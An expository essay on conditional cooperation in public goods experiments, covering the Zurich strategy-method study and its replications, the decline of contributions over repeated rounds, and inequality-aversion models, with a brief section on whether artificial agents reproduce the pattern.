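# Conditional cooperation in humans and whether artificial agents reproduce it

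## The public goods game and how conditional cooperation was found

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to contribute to a shared good when others contribute or are expected to, and to give less or nothing when they do not. For example, a conditional cooperator joins the street clean-up if the neighbours turn out, but stays at home in a year when nobody does. Economists study this tendency mostly in the laboratory, where people play a small game for real money. The experimenter can set what each person stands to gain and record how much they give.

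Conditional cooperation falls between selfishness and pure altruism. The rational, selfish person of standard economic theory gives nothing to a shared good, and a pure altruist gives generously, regardless of what others do. In experiments, people give far more than selfishness predicts, vary widely in how much they give, and give less as the game is repeated. Conditional cooperation is one possible explanation for all three findings. Much of the evidence for it comes from a single experimental design, first run with 44 students in Zurich.

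### The game

In a public goods game each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used groups of four with 20 tokens each. A player *i* who contributes *g*ᵢ tokens earns

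π*ᵢ* = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)

The first part, 20 − *g*ᵢ, is what the player keeps, and the rest is the player's share of the pool. Each token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. This 0.4 is called the marginal per-capita return. The four players together receive 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, so the group gains 0.6. The contributor loses 0.6, because only 0.4 of the token comes back.

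Suppose that each of the four players either gives all 20 tokens or keeps them all. Then one round pays as follows.

| Players who give 20 | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player in the top row who keeps the tokens instead of giving them earns 44 rather than 32. In the next row down, the same switch raises earnings from 24 to 36. Keeping earns a player 12 tokens more however many others give, but it reduces the earnings of each of the other three players by 8, so the group loses 12 overall. If all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 instead of the 32 they would have earned if all had given.

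A game with *n* players has this structure whenever the marginal per-capita return is between 1/*n* and 1, which for four players means between 0.25 and 1. Players would profit from their own contributions if the return were above 1, and each contribution would reduce the group's total earnings if it were below 1/*n*.

With two players who can only give everything or nothing, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A return of 0.4 is too low for two players because it is below one half, so they would earn less if both gave than if both kept their tokens. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2023) uses a return of 0.7. At that return, two players who both give their 20 tokens earn 28 each, and two who both keep them earn 20 each. If only one gives, the giver earns 14 and the keeper earns 34. Researchers call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and each player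 earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In some experiments the players move in turn, so the second can respond to the first. A second mover who cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection is the simplest kind of conditional cooperator.

### Why expectations are weak evidence

One way to look for conditional cooperation is to ask people how much they expect others to give, then check whether those who expect more also give more. Several research teams have found this correlation. Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, caution against relying on it because people tend to use their own choice to predict the choices of others, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

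One player might decide to give 15 tokens out of generosity and another to give none, without either caring what the rest of the group does. When asked to guess the average contribution of the others, each has little to go on except their own decision, so the first says 13 and the second says 3. Expectations and contributions then rise together across the two players, but only because their decisions shaped their guesses. As Li and Noussair recount, Kelley and Stahelski had observed in prisoner's dilemmas as early as 1970 that cooperators tend to think others are cooperative, while competitive players tend to think others are competitive. That observation fits conditioning and projection equally well.

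Watching people over many rounds also does not show why they give. A player who gives more after the others have given more may want to reciprocate, but she may also be acting out of self-interest. If the others are likely to stop giving when she stops, even a purely selfish player has reason to keep giving for a while.

The strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, deals with the projection problem by removing the player's need to guess what the others will do. The experimenter lists the others' possible actions, and the player states a response to each. In a public goods game, the responses form a contribution schedule, a list with one contribution for every possible average contribution of the others. A player who would give 8 tokens regardless of what the others give writes 8 in every row, whatever she believes about the group. Only a player whose giving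 depends on the others' giving has a reason to write different numbers.

### The Zurich experiment

Fischbacher and colleagues recruited 44 first- and second-semester undergraduates at the University of Zurich from various fields other than economics. The students formed 11 groups of four and knew they would play the game only once, so nobody could build a reputation or reward anyone later. Before deciding, every student correctly answered ten control questions about the game's payoffs. There was no time limit.

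Each student then made two decisions. First, they chose how many of the 20 tokens to contribute without knowing what the others would do. Then they filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution of the other three members from 0 to 20, rounded to whole tokens. In each row, they entered how many tokens they would contribute if the others contributed that average.

The experimenters made the table count for money by having one participant throw a four-sided die after everyone had finished. The die selected one member of each group, whose contribution was taken from the table, while the other three contributed what they had chosen in their ordinary decisions. In the paper's example, three members contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The fourth, selected by the die, wrote 5 in the row for 6, so she contributes 5 and the pool holds 23 tokens. Under the payoff formula,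 the four earn 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2 respectively. Each student had a one-in-four chance of being selected and could not know which row would apply, so a careless entry in any row might cost money.

In effect, three players move at once and a fourth moves last, after learning their average contribution. A selfish last mover does best by contributing zero in every row of the table. She doesn't need to guess the others' motives to see this, because they have already moved. A table whose entries rise with the average is therefore hard to explain by pure selfishness, unless the player has misunderstood the payoffs, as critics have since argued.

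The tables fell into a few recognisable shapes:

- Twenty-two students, half of the sample, were conditional cooperators. Sixteen had tables that rose and never fell, and four of these matched the others exactly in every row. Five more had a clear upward trend with small dips. Fischbacher and colleagues do not describe the twenty-second.
- Thirteen students (30%, which the paper's abstract rounds to a third) were free riders and entered zero in all 21 rows.
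- Six (14%) had "hump-shaped" tables. On average they came close to matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave steadily less as the others gave more.
- Of the remaining three, one gave a single token in every row and two showed no readable pattern.

Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average of the others, and only 11.9% of their entries were above it. Later writers use the term imperfect conditional cooperation for giving more when others give more, but less than they give. The paper does not report a slope, but its counts imply an upper limit. Thirteen of the 44 students gave nothing whatever the others gave, so the average contribution could not have exceeded about 14 tokens even when the others gave 20. Over the full range of the table, the average contribution therefore rose by at most about 0.7 of a token for each token from the others. Fischbacher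 and colleagues thought this shortfall, together with the free riders, helped explain why contributions fall when a group plays repeatedly.

The ordinary decisions are mostly consistent with the tables. Students gave 6.7 tokens on average, a third of what they had. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 and free riders 2.0. Some free riders may have given tokens in the hope that a conditional cooperator would follow, even though they then wrote zero 21 times in the table. When the experimenters asked for the table again in a questionnaire afterwards, with no money at stake, the answers were almost identical. This is evidence that the students had not filled in the table at random. It is weaker evidence that their responses would stay the same as they gained experience of the game, because they had learned nothing new in between.

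### Does the table put the idea into people's heads?

The strategy method also has a drawback. A table with one row for each thing the others might do can seem to invite a different answer in each row. Levati and Zultan argue that some participants may take this as a recommendation and condition their giving when they would not otherwise have thought to. The thirteen free riders in Zurich evidently did not feel obliged to vary their answers, but we cannot tell from the Zurich data how many of the 22 conditional cooperators varied theirs only because of the table.

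Levati and Zultan therefore looked for conditional cooperation in how people played, without asking them about it. They put 144 students in Jena into groups of four for four rounds of three minutes each. During a round, players could click a button to add one unit at a time to the pool. Half of the groups saw each other's contributions as they happened, and the other half saw them only after the round. A conditional cooperator with live information should give a unit, wait for others to give, and then give again. Levati and Zultan measured this waiting by counting how many group members, including the player, contributed between two of that player's clicks. The count averaged 1.89 with live information and 1.52 without it for players with larger endowments, and 2.31 and 1.59 for those with smaller endowments. Groups with live information also gave more, about 25 of their 40 units compared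 with 20.

Players who had never seen a contribution table thus also adjusted their giving to what others gave. Their reasons are less clear than those of the Zurich players, because the groups stayed together and some players may have been bargaining, holding back a unit to get someone else to contribute one.

A third approach changes people's expectations experimentally. *Who Cooperates?* (2017) reports on a public goods game that 8,500 people played as part of representative surveys in four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and France. The researchers induced different expectations about others' cooperation in different participants. Expecting more cooperation caused people to contribute significantly more. Projection cannot explain this result, because the researchers changed the expectations themselves.

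The three designs have different weaknesses, so those weaknesses probably do not explain why all three gave the same result. The finding that some people base how much they give on how much others give therefore seems secure.

### How common the pattern is

The same surveys classified almost 50% of the population of the four countries as conditional cooperators. This is close to the share among the Zurich students, so the student sample was not unusual. But conditional cooperators were on average richer, younger and better educated than other people, so student samples may still overstate their share somewhat.

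Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined data from 17 replications of the Zurich design, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and classified them all by the same rules. On average, about 61% of participants were conditional cooperators, 19% were free riders and 10% were hump-shaped contributors. Very few gave a fixed amount above the minimum regardless of what others gave. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 40.7% to 77.6% across studies, according to Li and Noussair's account of the review. One replication suggests that this share varies less by country than the shares of the other types. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as there had been in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

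Li and Noussair found that conditional cooperation was about as common in larger groups as in pairs, even though a group average hides each person's behaviour. In their experiment, 66 undergraduates in Arizona each filled in a table for groups of two, four and eight. Conditional cooperators made up 45%, 48% and 48% respectively, and two thirds of the students kept the same type in all three. Ordinary contributions averaged 4.9 tokens in pairs, compared with 6.8 and 7.2 in the larger groups. Li and Noussair attribute the lower contributions in pairs to more pessimistic beliefs about a single partner. Because they held the marginal per-capita return at 0.7, each token contributed also produced a larger total return in larger groups (1.4 tokens in a pair, 5.6 in a group of eight), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size.

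People whose cooperation type stays the same when group size changes can still switch type when the payoffs change. Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which the second player saw the first player's move. Few second movers cooperated conditionally in all eight, and most changed strategy from one game to another. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would have gained them little or cost the first mover a lot. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait but arises from the game's incentives together with a person's underlying concern for others. An estimate such as "half of people are conditional cooperators" therefore depends on the game used to measure it.

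### How the sorting rules move the shares

The number of people classified as conditional cooperators also depends on the classification method. Fischbacher and colleagues counted a table as conditionally cooperative if its entries rose without ever falling, or if it had a statistically significant upward trend. Li and Noussair showed graphs of the tables to three student coders and used the majority's classification. Thöni and Volk noticed that the replications applied inconsistent criteria, so they adopted a numerical rule under which a table qualifies if the correlation between own and others' contributions is at least 0.5, or if the entries never fall and the last is higher than the first.

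Such a rule is clear, but it ignores how much a person gives. Suppose a player gives nothing when the others average less than 10 tokens, and one token when they average 10 or more. The entries never fall and the last exceeds the first, so the rule puts this player in the same class as someone who matches every token. One remedy is to split the class. In *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018) used a clustering algorithm to group similar tables from six earlier studies. They obtained four types that cover about 90% of participants, with separate groups for strong and weak conditional cooperators. Another remedy is to drop types. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) collected schedules from 7,236 people in six countries, fitted a straight line to each person's answers and used its slope as the measure. An exact matcher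 has a slope of 1. The one-token player has a slope of about 0.07, which better describes someone who is nearly a free rider.

Classification rules that suit one population can also fail in another. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked 1,248 households in rural Mozambique how much of a gift of 100 meticais (about $1.55) they would donate to a school meals programme for each number of other households donating, from none to seven. Thöni and Volk's rules classified 16% of them as conditional cooperators and left 57% unclassified. Allen and colleagues then added two mirror-image types. Thirty per cent of households gave less as more of their neighbours gave, and 19% gave less up to a point and then more. The share of conditional cooperators fell to 14% because some of the same answers now fitted a new type better.

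This is the sharpest exception to the pattern, though it comes from a discussion paper that has not had formal outside review. The task also differed from the Zurich game. Interviewers read the questions aloud one at a time, the questions specified how many others gave rather than how much they gave, and the good was a real programme that needed soap and volunteers. A household that wants the soap bought has less reason to pay for it once the neighbours have paid. That reasoning does not apply in the linear game, where the hundredth token in the pool does as much good as the first. The Mozambican results may therefore reflect the good more than the people, but nearly all the earlier studies took place in rich countries, mostly with students, so they cannot rule out a difference in the people.

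Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) classified 2,938 participants by their pattern of contributions over repeated rounds, rather than by a single table, and found that 21.4% belonged to a group that earlier models had not covered. A table from a one-shot game shows what a person would do at one moment, so it may miss people whose way of responding changes as they play.

### The same question for artificial agents

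Researchers now also have computer programs play these games, which raises the question of whether artificial agents respond to others as people do or only produce similar averages. A program that always contributed 6.7 tokens would match the Zurich students' average exactly without being a conditional cooperator. Telling the two apart requires examining the program's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, whether learned or written by a programmer. (A contribution schedule is a policy for a one-round game.) Some agents get their policy through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Others are large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, to predict how a text continues. A researcher can describe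 the game to such a model in ordinary words and read its contribution from the reply. The first kind of agent may have been trained without any data on human choices, while the second has been trained on many descriptions of them, so the two could reach a human-looking average in different ways.

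## Why contributions fall when the game is repeated

In each round of a repeated game, players contribute at the same time, so they have to guess the others' average contribution before they can follow their own contribution schedules. After each round, they see what the group gave and can revise their guess. Together, the schedules and guesses can produce the usual pattern in these experiments, in which contributions start near half the endowment and then decline. Groups of language models do not always follow this pattern.

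The obvious explanation for the decline is that players gradually learn they earn more by keeping their tokens. Conditional cooperation could also explain it, even if players learn nothing about the payoffs and become no more selfish.

### A worked decline

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each. One is a free rider, and the other three are conditional cooperators who each give 0.9 times the average they last saw the others give. The three have no earlier contributions to go by in the first round, so suppose they expect the others to give 12 tokens on average. Each of them then gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 tokens.

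Each conditional cooperator then sees that two of the others gave 10.8 and one gave nothing, an average of 7.2. In the second round each gives 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. The average of the others is now 4.32, so in the third round each gives 3.89. Their contributions fall by 40% every round because the average each one sees is two thirds of their own contribution, and they give 0.9 of that average in the next round (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6).

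If a fourth conditional cooperator replaces the free rider, everyone gives 10.8 in the first round and sees the others do the same. They give 9.72 in the second round and 8.75 in the third, so contributions fall by only 10% per round.

| Round | Each of three conditional cooperators, with one free rider | Group average with the free rider | Each of four conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
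| 1 | 10.80 | 8.10 | 10.80 |
| 2 | 6.48 | 4.86 | 9.72 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 2.92 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 | 7.87 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 7.09 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 4.18 |

By the tenth round, the three conditional cooperators each give about a tenth of a token. They are still following the rule they started with and would give 10.8 tokens again if they expected others to give 12, but anyone who saw only that round would take them for free riders.

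Real players probably don't discard their old expectation after a single round. Suppose that all the players in a group are alike, that each gives a share *k* of what they expect from the others, and that each forms a new expectation by putting weight *w* on what they just saw and the rest on their old expectation. Then

new expectation = (1 − *w*) × old expectation + *w* × *k* × old expectation = [1 − *w*(1 − *k*)] × old expectation

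If players give exactly what they expect others to give (*k* = 1), contributions stay where they started. If they give less than they expect, contributions fall, and *w*, the weight they put on what they last saw when updating their expectations, affects only the speed. With *k* = 0.9, players who expect whatever they last saw (*w* = 1) reduce their giving by 10% per round. Players who move their expectations only 40% of the way toward what they saw (*w* = 0.4) reduce it by 4% per round.

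### Schedules and beliefs from the same people

Testing this account on real players requires each person's schedule and expectations as well as their contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected all three from 140 students in Zurich, using the same game as the earlier Zurich experiment.

Each student filled in a contribution schedule and then played ten rounds, with the order reversed in three of the six sessions. The experimenters reshuffled the groups at random after every round, so students had little reason to give now in the hope of a return later. In each round, students stated the average contribution they expected from the other three group members and earned a small bonus for accuracy (about 80 US cents for an exact answer). They then learned the total their group had given.

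Based on their schedules, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders, 12% were hump-shaped contributors and 10% showed no clear pattern. Students who filled in their schedules after playing ten rounds, during which contributions fell, gave much the same answers as those who had not yet played. This supports Fischbacher and Gächter's view that the schedules measure something fairly stable.

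Contributions started at an average of 8 tokens and declined in all six sessions, by about 0.64 tokens per round. Expectations of others' contributions also declined. In almost every round of every session, the average contribution was below the average expectation, as we would expect if people give less than they think others will.

Fischbacher and Gächter then estimated how the students revised their expectations:

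expectation = 0.569 × previous expectation + 0.415 × what the others just gave + 0.118

A student who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. The students revised their expectations in much the same way in the first five rounds as in the last five.

Contributions were harder to predict. For each student and round, Fischbacher and Gächter used the student's schedule to turn their stated expectation into a predicted contribution. Each extra predicted token meant only 0.24 more tokens given, rather than the one token it would have meant if the schedules were a perfect guide. Each extra token of expectation added a further 0.67. Without the students whose schedules had no clear pattern, the two figures were 0.44 and 0.55.

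During play, students gave an amount between their schedule and an exact match. Most schedules lie below an exact match, so most students gave more during play than their schedules specified. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have done so to keep expectations high among the people they might meet later. Over the rounds, students' contributions moved closer to their schedules.

A person's schedule also only moderately predicted how that person played. The correlation was 0.39 between the slope of the schedule and the slope of people's actual contributions against what they expected others to contribute. While 23% of students had a free rider's schedule, only 14% gave nothing in all ten rounds.

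### What the simulations attribute to each cause

To find out why contributions fell, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with artificial players. They started each simulation from the students' actual first-round choices and expectations and kept the same sequence of groups. They then varied how the artificial players contributed and formed expectations.

| How the simulated players give | They expect what they last saw | They revise expectations as the students did |
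|---|---|---|
| They match their expectation exactly | Stable at 8 tokens | Stable |
| They follow the students' individual schedules | Falls much faster than the real contributions | Follows the real contributions closely |
| They all follow the average schedule | Similar to the individual schedules, but stops falling near the end | Similar to the individual schedules, but stops falling near the end |

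(In the simulation that followed the real contributions closely, players combined their schedules with their expectations, using the weights estimated from the students' play.)

Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations show that imperfect matching matters most in the decline. Contributions held steady when the simulated players matched exactly and fell when they used real schedules, whichever way they formed expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter do not divide the decline into exact percentages for imperfect matching, belief updating and the mix of types, and because these causes interact, any exact division would be somewhat arbitrary.

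Belief updating explains little of the fall. The two weights in the expectation equation add up to 0.984, so if we ignore the constant, expectations would shrink by 1.6% per round even if everyone contributed exactly what they expected from others. Over nine rounds, this would reduce contributions by at most 14%, or about 1.1 tokens from a start of 8. Contributions actually fell by nearly 6 tokens, so belief updating accounts for at most about a fifth of the decline. Its share is probably close to zero, because 0.984 is statistically indistinguishable from 1 and the constant offsets most of the shrinkage. If anything, belief updating slowed the decline, because students kept expecting higher contributions than they had just seen.

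The mix of types made little difference until the last few rounds. On the average schedule, a person contributes 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the average contribution of the others. If everyone followed it, contributions would level off at about 1.7 tokens, where each person's contribution equals the average of the others. But the real students' contributions kept falling, as did those of simulated players with individual schedules.

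This is consistent with the worked example, where one free rider made the decline four times as fast, because the students' average schedule already includes the free riders' zeros. We can average the example in the same way by replacing the three conditional cooperators and the free rider with four players who each give 0.675 of what they see. Their contributions would be 8.1, 5.47 and 3.69, compared with a group average of 8.1, 4.86 and 2.92 in the mixed group. Free riders therefore speed up the decline mostly by lowering the average response, and whether that low response comes from a few people or from everyone matters much less.

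Contributions would have fallen even without free riders. Excluding the 23% of students with a free rider's schedule raises the average slope from 0.425 to about 0.55, which is still far below the slope of 1 that an exact match would require.

I would put less weight on how closely the best simulation fits. When Fischbacher and Gächter regressed actual contributions on simulated ones, the slope was 1.002, where the ideal is 1. But they had estimated the rules for giving and for revising expectations from the same ten rounds that the simulation then reproduced. Predicting how contributions change in new groups would be a harder test. The simulations also take the shallow schedules as given, so they would fit just as well if those schedules came from confusion rather than social motives.

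### Villages in Honduras

Contributions do not fall this steeply everywhere. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports on ten rounds of the game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Groups of five stayed together throughout, but nobody knew which neighbours were in their group or how many rounds there would be. Each player received 12 lempiras per round and the experimenters doubled the pool, so the marginal per-capita return was 0.4, as in Zurich. Players earned between 98 and 290 lempiras per session, in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day.

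The villagers' average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or roughly 15%, while the Zurich students' contributions fell by about 70%. The villagers' contributions also spread out. Between the first round and the last, the number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, but the number giving everything hardly changed (223 to 227). After the third round the contributions formed two clusters, one low and one high. Papamichalis and colleagues sorted the players by their contributions over all ten rounds into a high group of 1,826 and a low group of 765.

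Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a tipping process, in which early cooperation encourages more cooperation and too little of it early on keeps people at a low level. They estimate that a village had an even chance of finishing at a high level when about 60% of its players started above 5.75 lempiras. The belief-and-schedule model allows for something similar. Groups whose members match others' contributions almost exactly would stay close to the level they first expected, so small differences at the start would last.

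However, several of the paper's own results count against the idea that groups diverged:

- At a tipping point, contributions just above the threshold should rise and those just below it should fall. The villagers did the opposite. Players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and players who gave more than that tended to give less.
- If groups had followed different paths, members of the same group should have come to resemble each other. Yet differences between individual players accounted for 62% of the variation in contributions, differences between villages for 3%, and differences between groups for almost none.
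- About 43% of players crossed the line between low and high giving (6 lempiras) at least twice, so many of the individual paths were not very durable.

The results fit lasting differences between people better than they fit diverging groups. Free riders also seem to have lowered other members' contributions less than in the worked example. Groups with more free riders had more members on the low path, but the free riders were all on that path themselves, and their presence alone is enough to explain roughly the whole difference.

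Papamichalis and colleagues classify 48.4% of the villagers as conditional cooperators, close to the share in the first Zurich experiment. But they inferred this from how each person's giving changed with the group's previous giving, without collecting contribution schedules or expectations, so they cannot tell whether a villager gave less because of a shallow schedule or a pessimistic guess about what others would give. Their estimates of the average response also vary widely with the statistical model, from almost nothing to 0.75 and even 1 lempira for each lempira the others gave. A response of 1 would keep contributions stable, while a response near zero would mean that villagers hardly reacted to each other.

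The slower decline is therefore better established than its cause. The Honduran experiment differed from the Zurich one in its participants, stakes, fixed groups and unknown number of rounds, and any of these differences might have kept contributions up.

### When other players may use AI

Another way to separate schedules from beliefs is to change what people know about their group and then measure both. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment of this kind, run from Bonn, using a single round of the four-player game with 20 tokens. The main comparison involved 161 people, none of whom could use AI. 81 of them knew that the same ban applied to everyone in their group. The other 80 knew that the ban did not apply to everyone, so some members of their group might be consulting AI.

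People whose group members might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 contributed in the other condition. The evidence for this difference is not very strong (p = 0.042). Conditional cooperators made up 80% of people in the AI condition and 73% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the share of free riders was almost the same in both.

If people's schedules had stayed the same, lower expectations of others would explain only a small part of the fall in contributions. Expected contributions fell from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens, which was not statistically significant. Even someone who matched their expectation exactly would have given only half a token less, whereas contributions fell by more than two. There was a much clearer fall, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens, in what participants thought others would consider an appropriate contribution. Participants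 also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube think this distance may have weakened people's sense of obligation, though they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design which change caused the lower contributions.

Participants had little basis for predicting what AI would advise. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two language models for advice on the decision 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

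The share of conditional cooperators was stable, but the average response to each token the others gave was 0.14 tokens smaller. A change of that size could make contributions fall much faster in a repeated game. Among the four conditional cooperators in the worked example, reducing the response from 0.9 to 0.76 would make contributions fall by 24% per round instead of 10%. Atella-Suri and Kube's participants played only one round, so their experiment does not show whether contributions would fall faster.

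The same participants also played a second game, in which the group's return depended on the lowest effort anyone chose. When others might use AI, people expected an average effort of 9.41 instead of 11.38, and their own effort fell by a similar amount, from 12.62 to 10.40. Their schedules were almost identical in the two conditions, which made the change in expectations easier to separate from any change in schedules than in the first game. But in the second game, a selfish player also does best by matching the lowest effort they expect from the others, so people may have lowered their effort because they expected less from others, without any social motive.

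## The view that people want to match what others give

A purely selfish player would enter zero in every row of a contribution schedule. When a player's entries rise with the others' contributions, the natural explanation is that she cares about something besides her own earnings, and that it depends on what the others did.

Economists have proposed several motives for why a person might match what others give. She may dislike coming out ahead of people who gave more than she did. She may want to repay a kindness, or to avoid letting down people who counted on her. Or she may think that everyone ought to do their share. Any of these motives can lead her to give more when others give more in the standard game, so researchers have had to change the game to tell them apart.

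### Why generosity alone is not enough

Pure altruism, the obvious alternative, does not explain why people give more when others give more. A pure altruist values other people's earnings as well as her own. At a return of 0.4, each token she gives costs her 0.6 and brings the other three 1.2 in total. If she values a token for someone else at more than half a token for herself, she should give all 20, and if she values it at less, she should give nothing. The others' contributions change neither the cost nor the benefit of giving, so her schedule is flat at either 20 or 0.

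This assumes that she values every token equally, whoever gets it. If she thought that richer people needed tokens less, her schedule could rise with the amount others give. When the others give 10 tokens each and she gives none, she ends up with 32 and they end up with 22, so she has more reason to give than when nobody gives and everyone has 20. But then she is giving because she has more than they do, which is a different motive from wanting them to have more.

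Warm glow, the economist James Andreoni's name for the satisfaction people get from giving, has the same problem, because it depends only on how much she gives. The others' contributions do make her richer, by 1.2 tokens for each token of their average, and she might use some of that to give more. But matching one more token costs her 0.6, so to match exactly she would have to spend half of every such gain on the glow. Schedules in which people give the same positive amount whatever others give were also very rare in the studies that Thöni and Volk reviewed, so neither motive in its simple form describes many people.

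### Disliking unequal earnings

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who care about how their earnings compare with those of others. In a group of *n*, player *i* gets the utility

U*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*, 0)

where π is earnings in money and the sums run over the other players. The weight α measures how much she minds earning less than others (disadvantageous inequality), and β measures how much she minds earning more (advantageous inequality). Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also kept β below 1, because someone with a higher β would burn her own money just to reduce her lead.

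The pool pays everyone the same amount, so in the public goods game two players' earnings differ only by what they kept. Suppose that each of the others gives *G* tokens and the player considers giving *G* − 1 instead of *G*. She keeps one more token and loses *m*, the marginal per-capita return, so she gains 1 − *m* in money. Her lead over each of the others grows by 1, which costs her β. She therefore matches if

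β > 1 − *m*

She needs a β above 0.6 at the usual return of 0.4, but only above 0.25 at a return of 0.75, because she gives up less by matching.

Giving *G* + 1 instead of *G* costs her 1 − *m* in money and leaves her one token behind everyone else, which lowers her utility by another α. So nobody gives more than the others, whatever their weights. This fits the Zurich schedules, where conditional cooperators' entries rarely exceeded the others' average.

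The model is less successful at explaining people who give something but less than the others. Each token a player holds back brings the same gain of 1 − *m* and the same loss of β, so a player who is better off holding back one token is better off holding back all of them. The model therefore predicts that a player with a β above 0.6 matches exactly in every row of the table and that a player with a lower β is a free rider. A mixture of the two types would give a group an average slope below 1, but it would not produce individual schedules in which someone gives 5 when the others give 10. Such schedules are common, while only four of the 44 Zurich students matched exactly.

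One way to repair the view is to assume that discomfort grows faster than the gap, so that people tolerate a small lead but not a large one. Another is to note that the table shows only an average, which may hide large differences among the others.

The model does better when the payoffs change. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees that the first has cooperated. If she cooperates too, both earn *R*. If she defects, she earns *T* and the first player earns only *S*. An inequality-averse second player returns the cooperation if

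β > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*)

With a return of 0.7 and 20 tokens each, *R* is 28, *T* is 34 and *S* is 14, so the threshold is 0.3. Reducing *T* to 31 lowers it to about 0.18, and reducing *S* to 4 lowers it to 0.2. A person whose β is 0.25 would defect in the original game and cooperate in both altered ones without any change in her attitude. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found such switching in their eight dilemmas. Their result is good evidence that people weigh the first mover's loss against their own gain, but weaker evidence for inequality aversion in particular, because an altruist would also respond to both changes.

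### When the others give unequal amounts

Cheung (2011), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, tested whether people respond only to the average of what others give. He put 123 students at an Australian university into groups of three. Each had 6 points and could give 0, 2, 4 or 6, with a return of 0.5. These options allow only ten combinations of what the other two members might give, and the students stated a contribution for each combination.

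If the others give 2 and 6, inequality aversion predicts that a player will give no more than 2, and exactly 2 if her β exceeds 0.5. Suppose she is considering 4. Giving one point less would gain her 0.5 in money, narrow the gap to the low contributor, who has more money than she does, and widen her lead over the high contributor. Each change in the gaps counts for half because there are two other players, so she would stay at 4 only if β were above 1 + α, which the model rules out. Robert Sugden had made much the same prediction in 1984 from a moral theory, in which people feel obliged to give as much as the least generous of the others, unless they would prefer everyone to give even less.

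Cheung classified 41 students as conditional cooperators based only on cases in which the others gave equal amounts, to avoid prejudging the result. These students gave less when the others' contributions were further apart, even though the average was the same.

| Others' average | Others more equal | Conditional cooperators give | Others less equal | Conditional cooperators give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
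| 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.61 | 0 and 4 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 2.20 | 0 and 6 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 3.02 | 2 and 6 | 2.49 |

In a regression over all ten cases, they gave 0.83 points more for each extra point in the others' average and 0.14 points less for each extra point of difference between the two others' contributions. An extra point from the lower contributor therefore raised their giving by 0.55 points, and one from the higher contributor raised it by 0.28.

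Cheung regards the results as compatible with both Fehr and Schmidt's model and Sugden's. The results go in the direction both models predict, but the simple versions predict that people match changes in the lower contribution one-for-one and ignore the higher. Under these versions, conditional cooperators would give nothing when one of the others gave nothing, but they gave between 1 and 1.4 points on average. Perhaps some of them followed the less generous player and others followed the average. The students who responded most strongly to equal contributions were also the most discouraged by unequal ones, so the effect does not come mainly from people who hardly responded to what others gave.

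The experiment also shows that inequality between the others' contributions cannot fully explain partial matching. When both of the others gave 6, there was no inequality between them to discourage anyone, but conditional cooperators still gave only 4.83 on average.

### Repaying kindness

An inequality-averse player cares only about how much each player ends up with, so she would respond the same way whether the others chose their contributions or the amounts were set by a die roll. A reciprocator rewards good intentions and punishes bad ones, so it matters to her whether the others chose what they gave.

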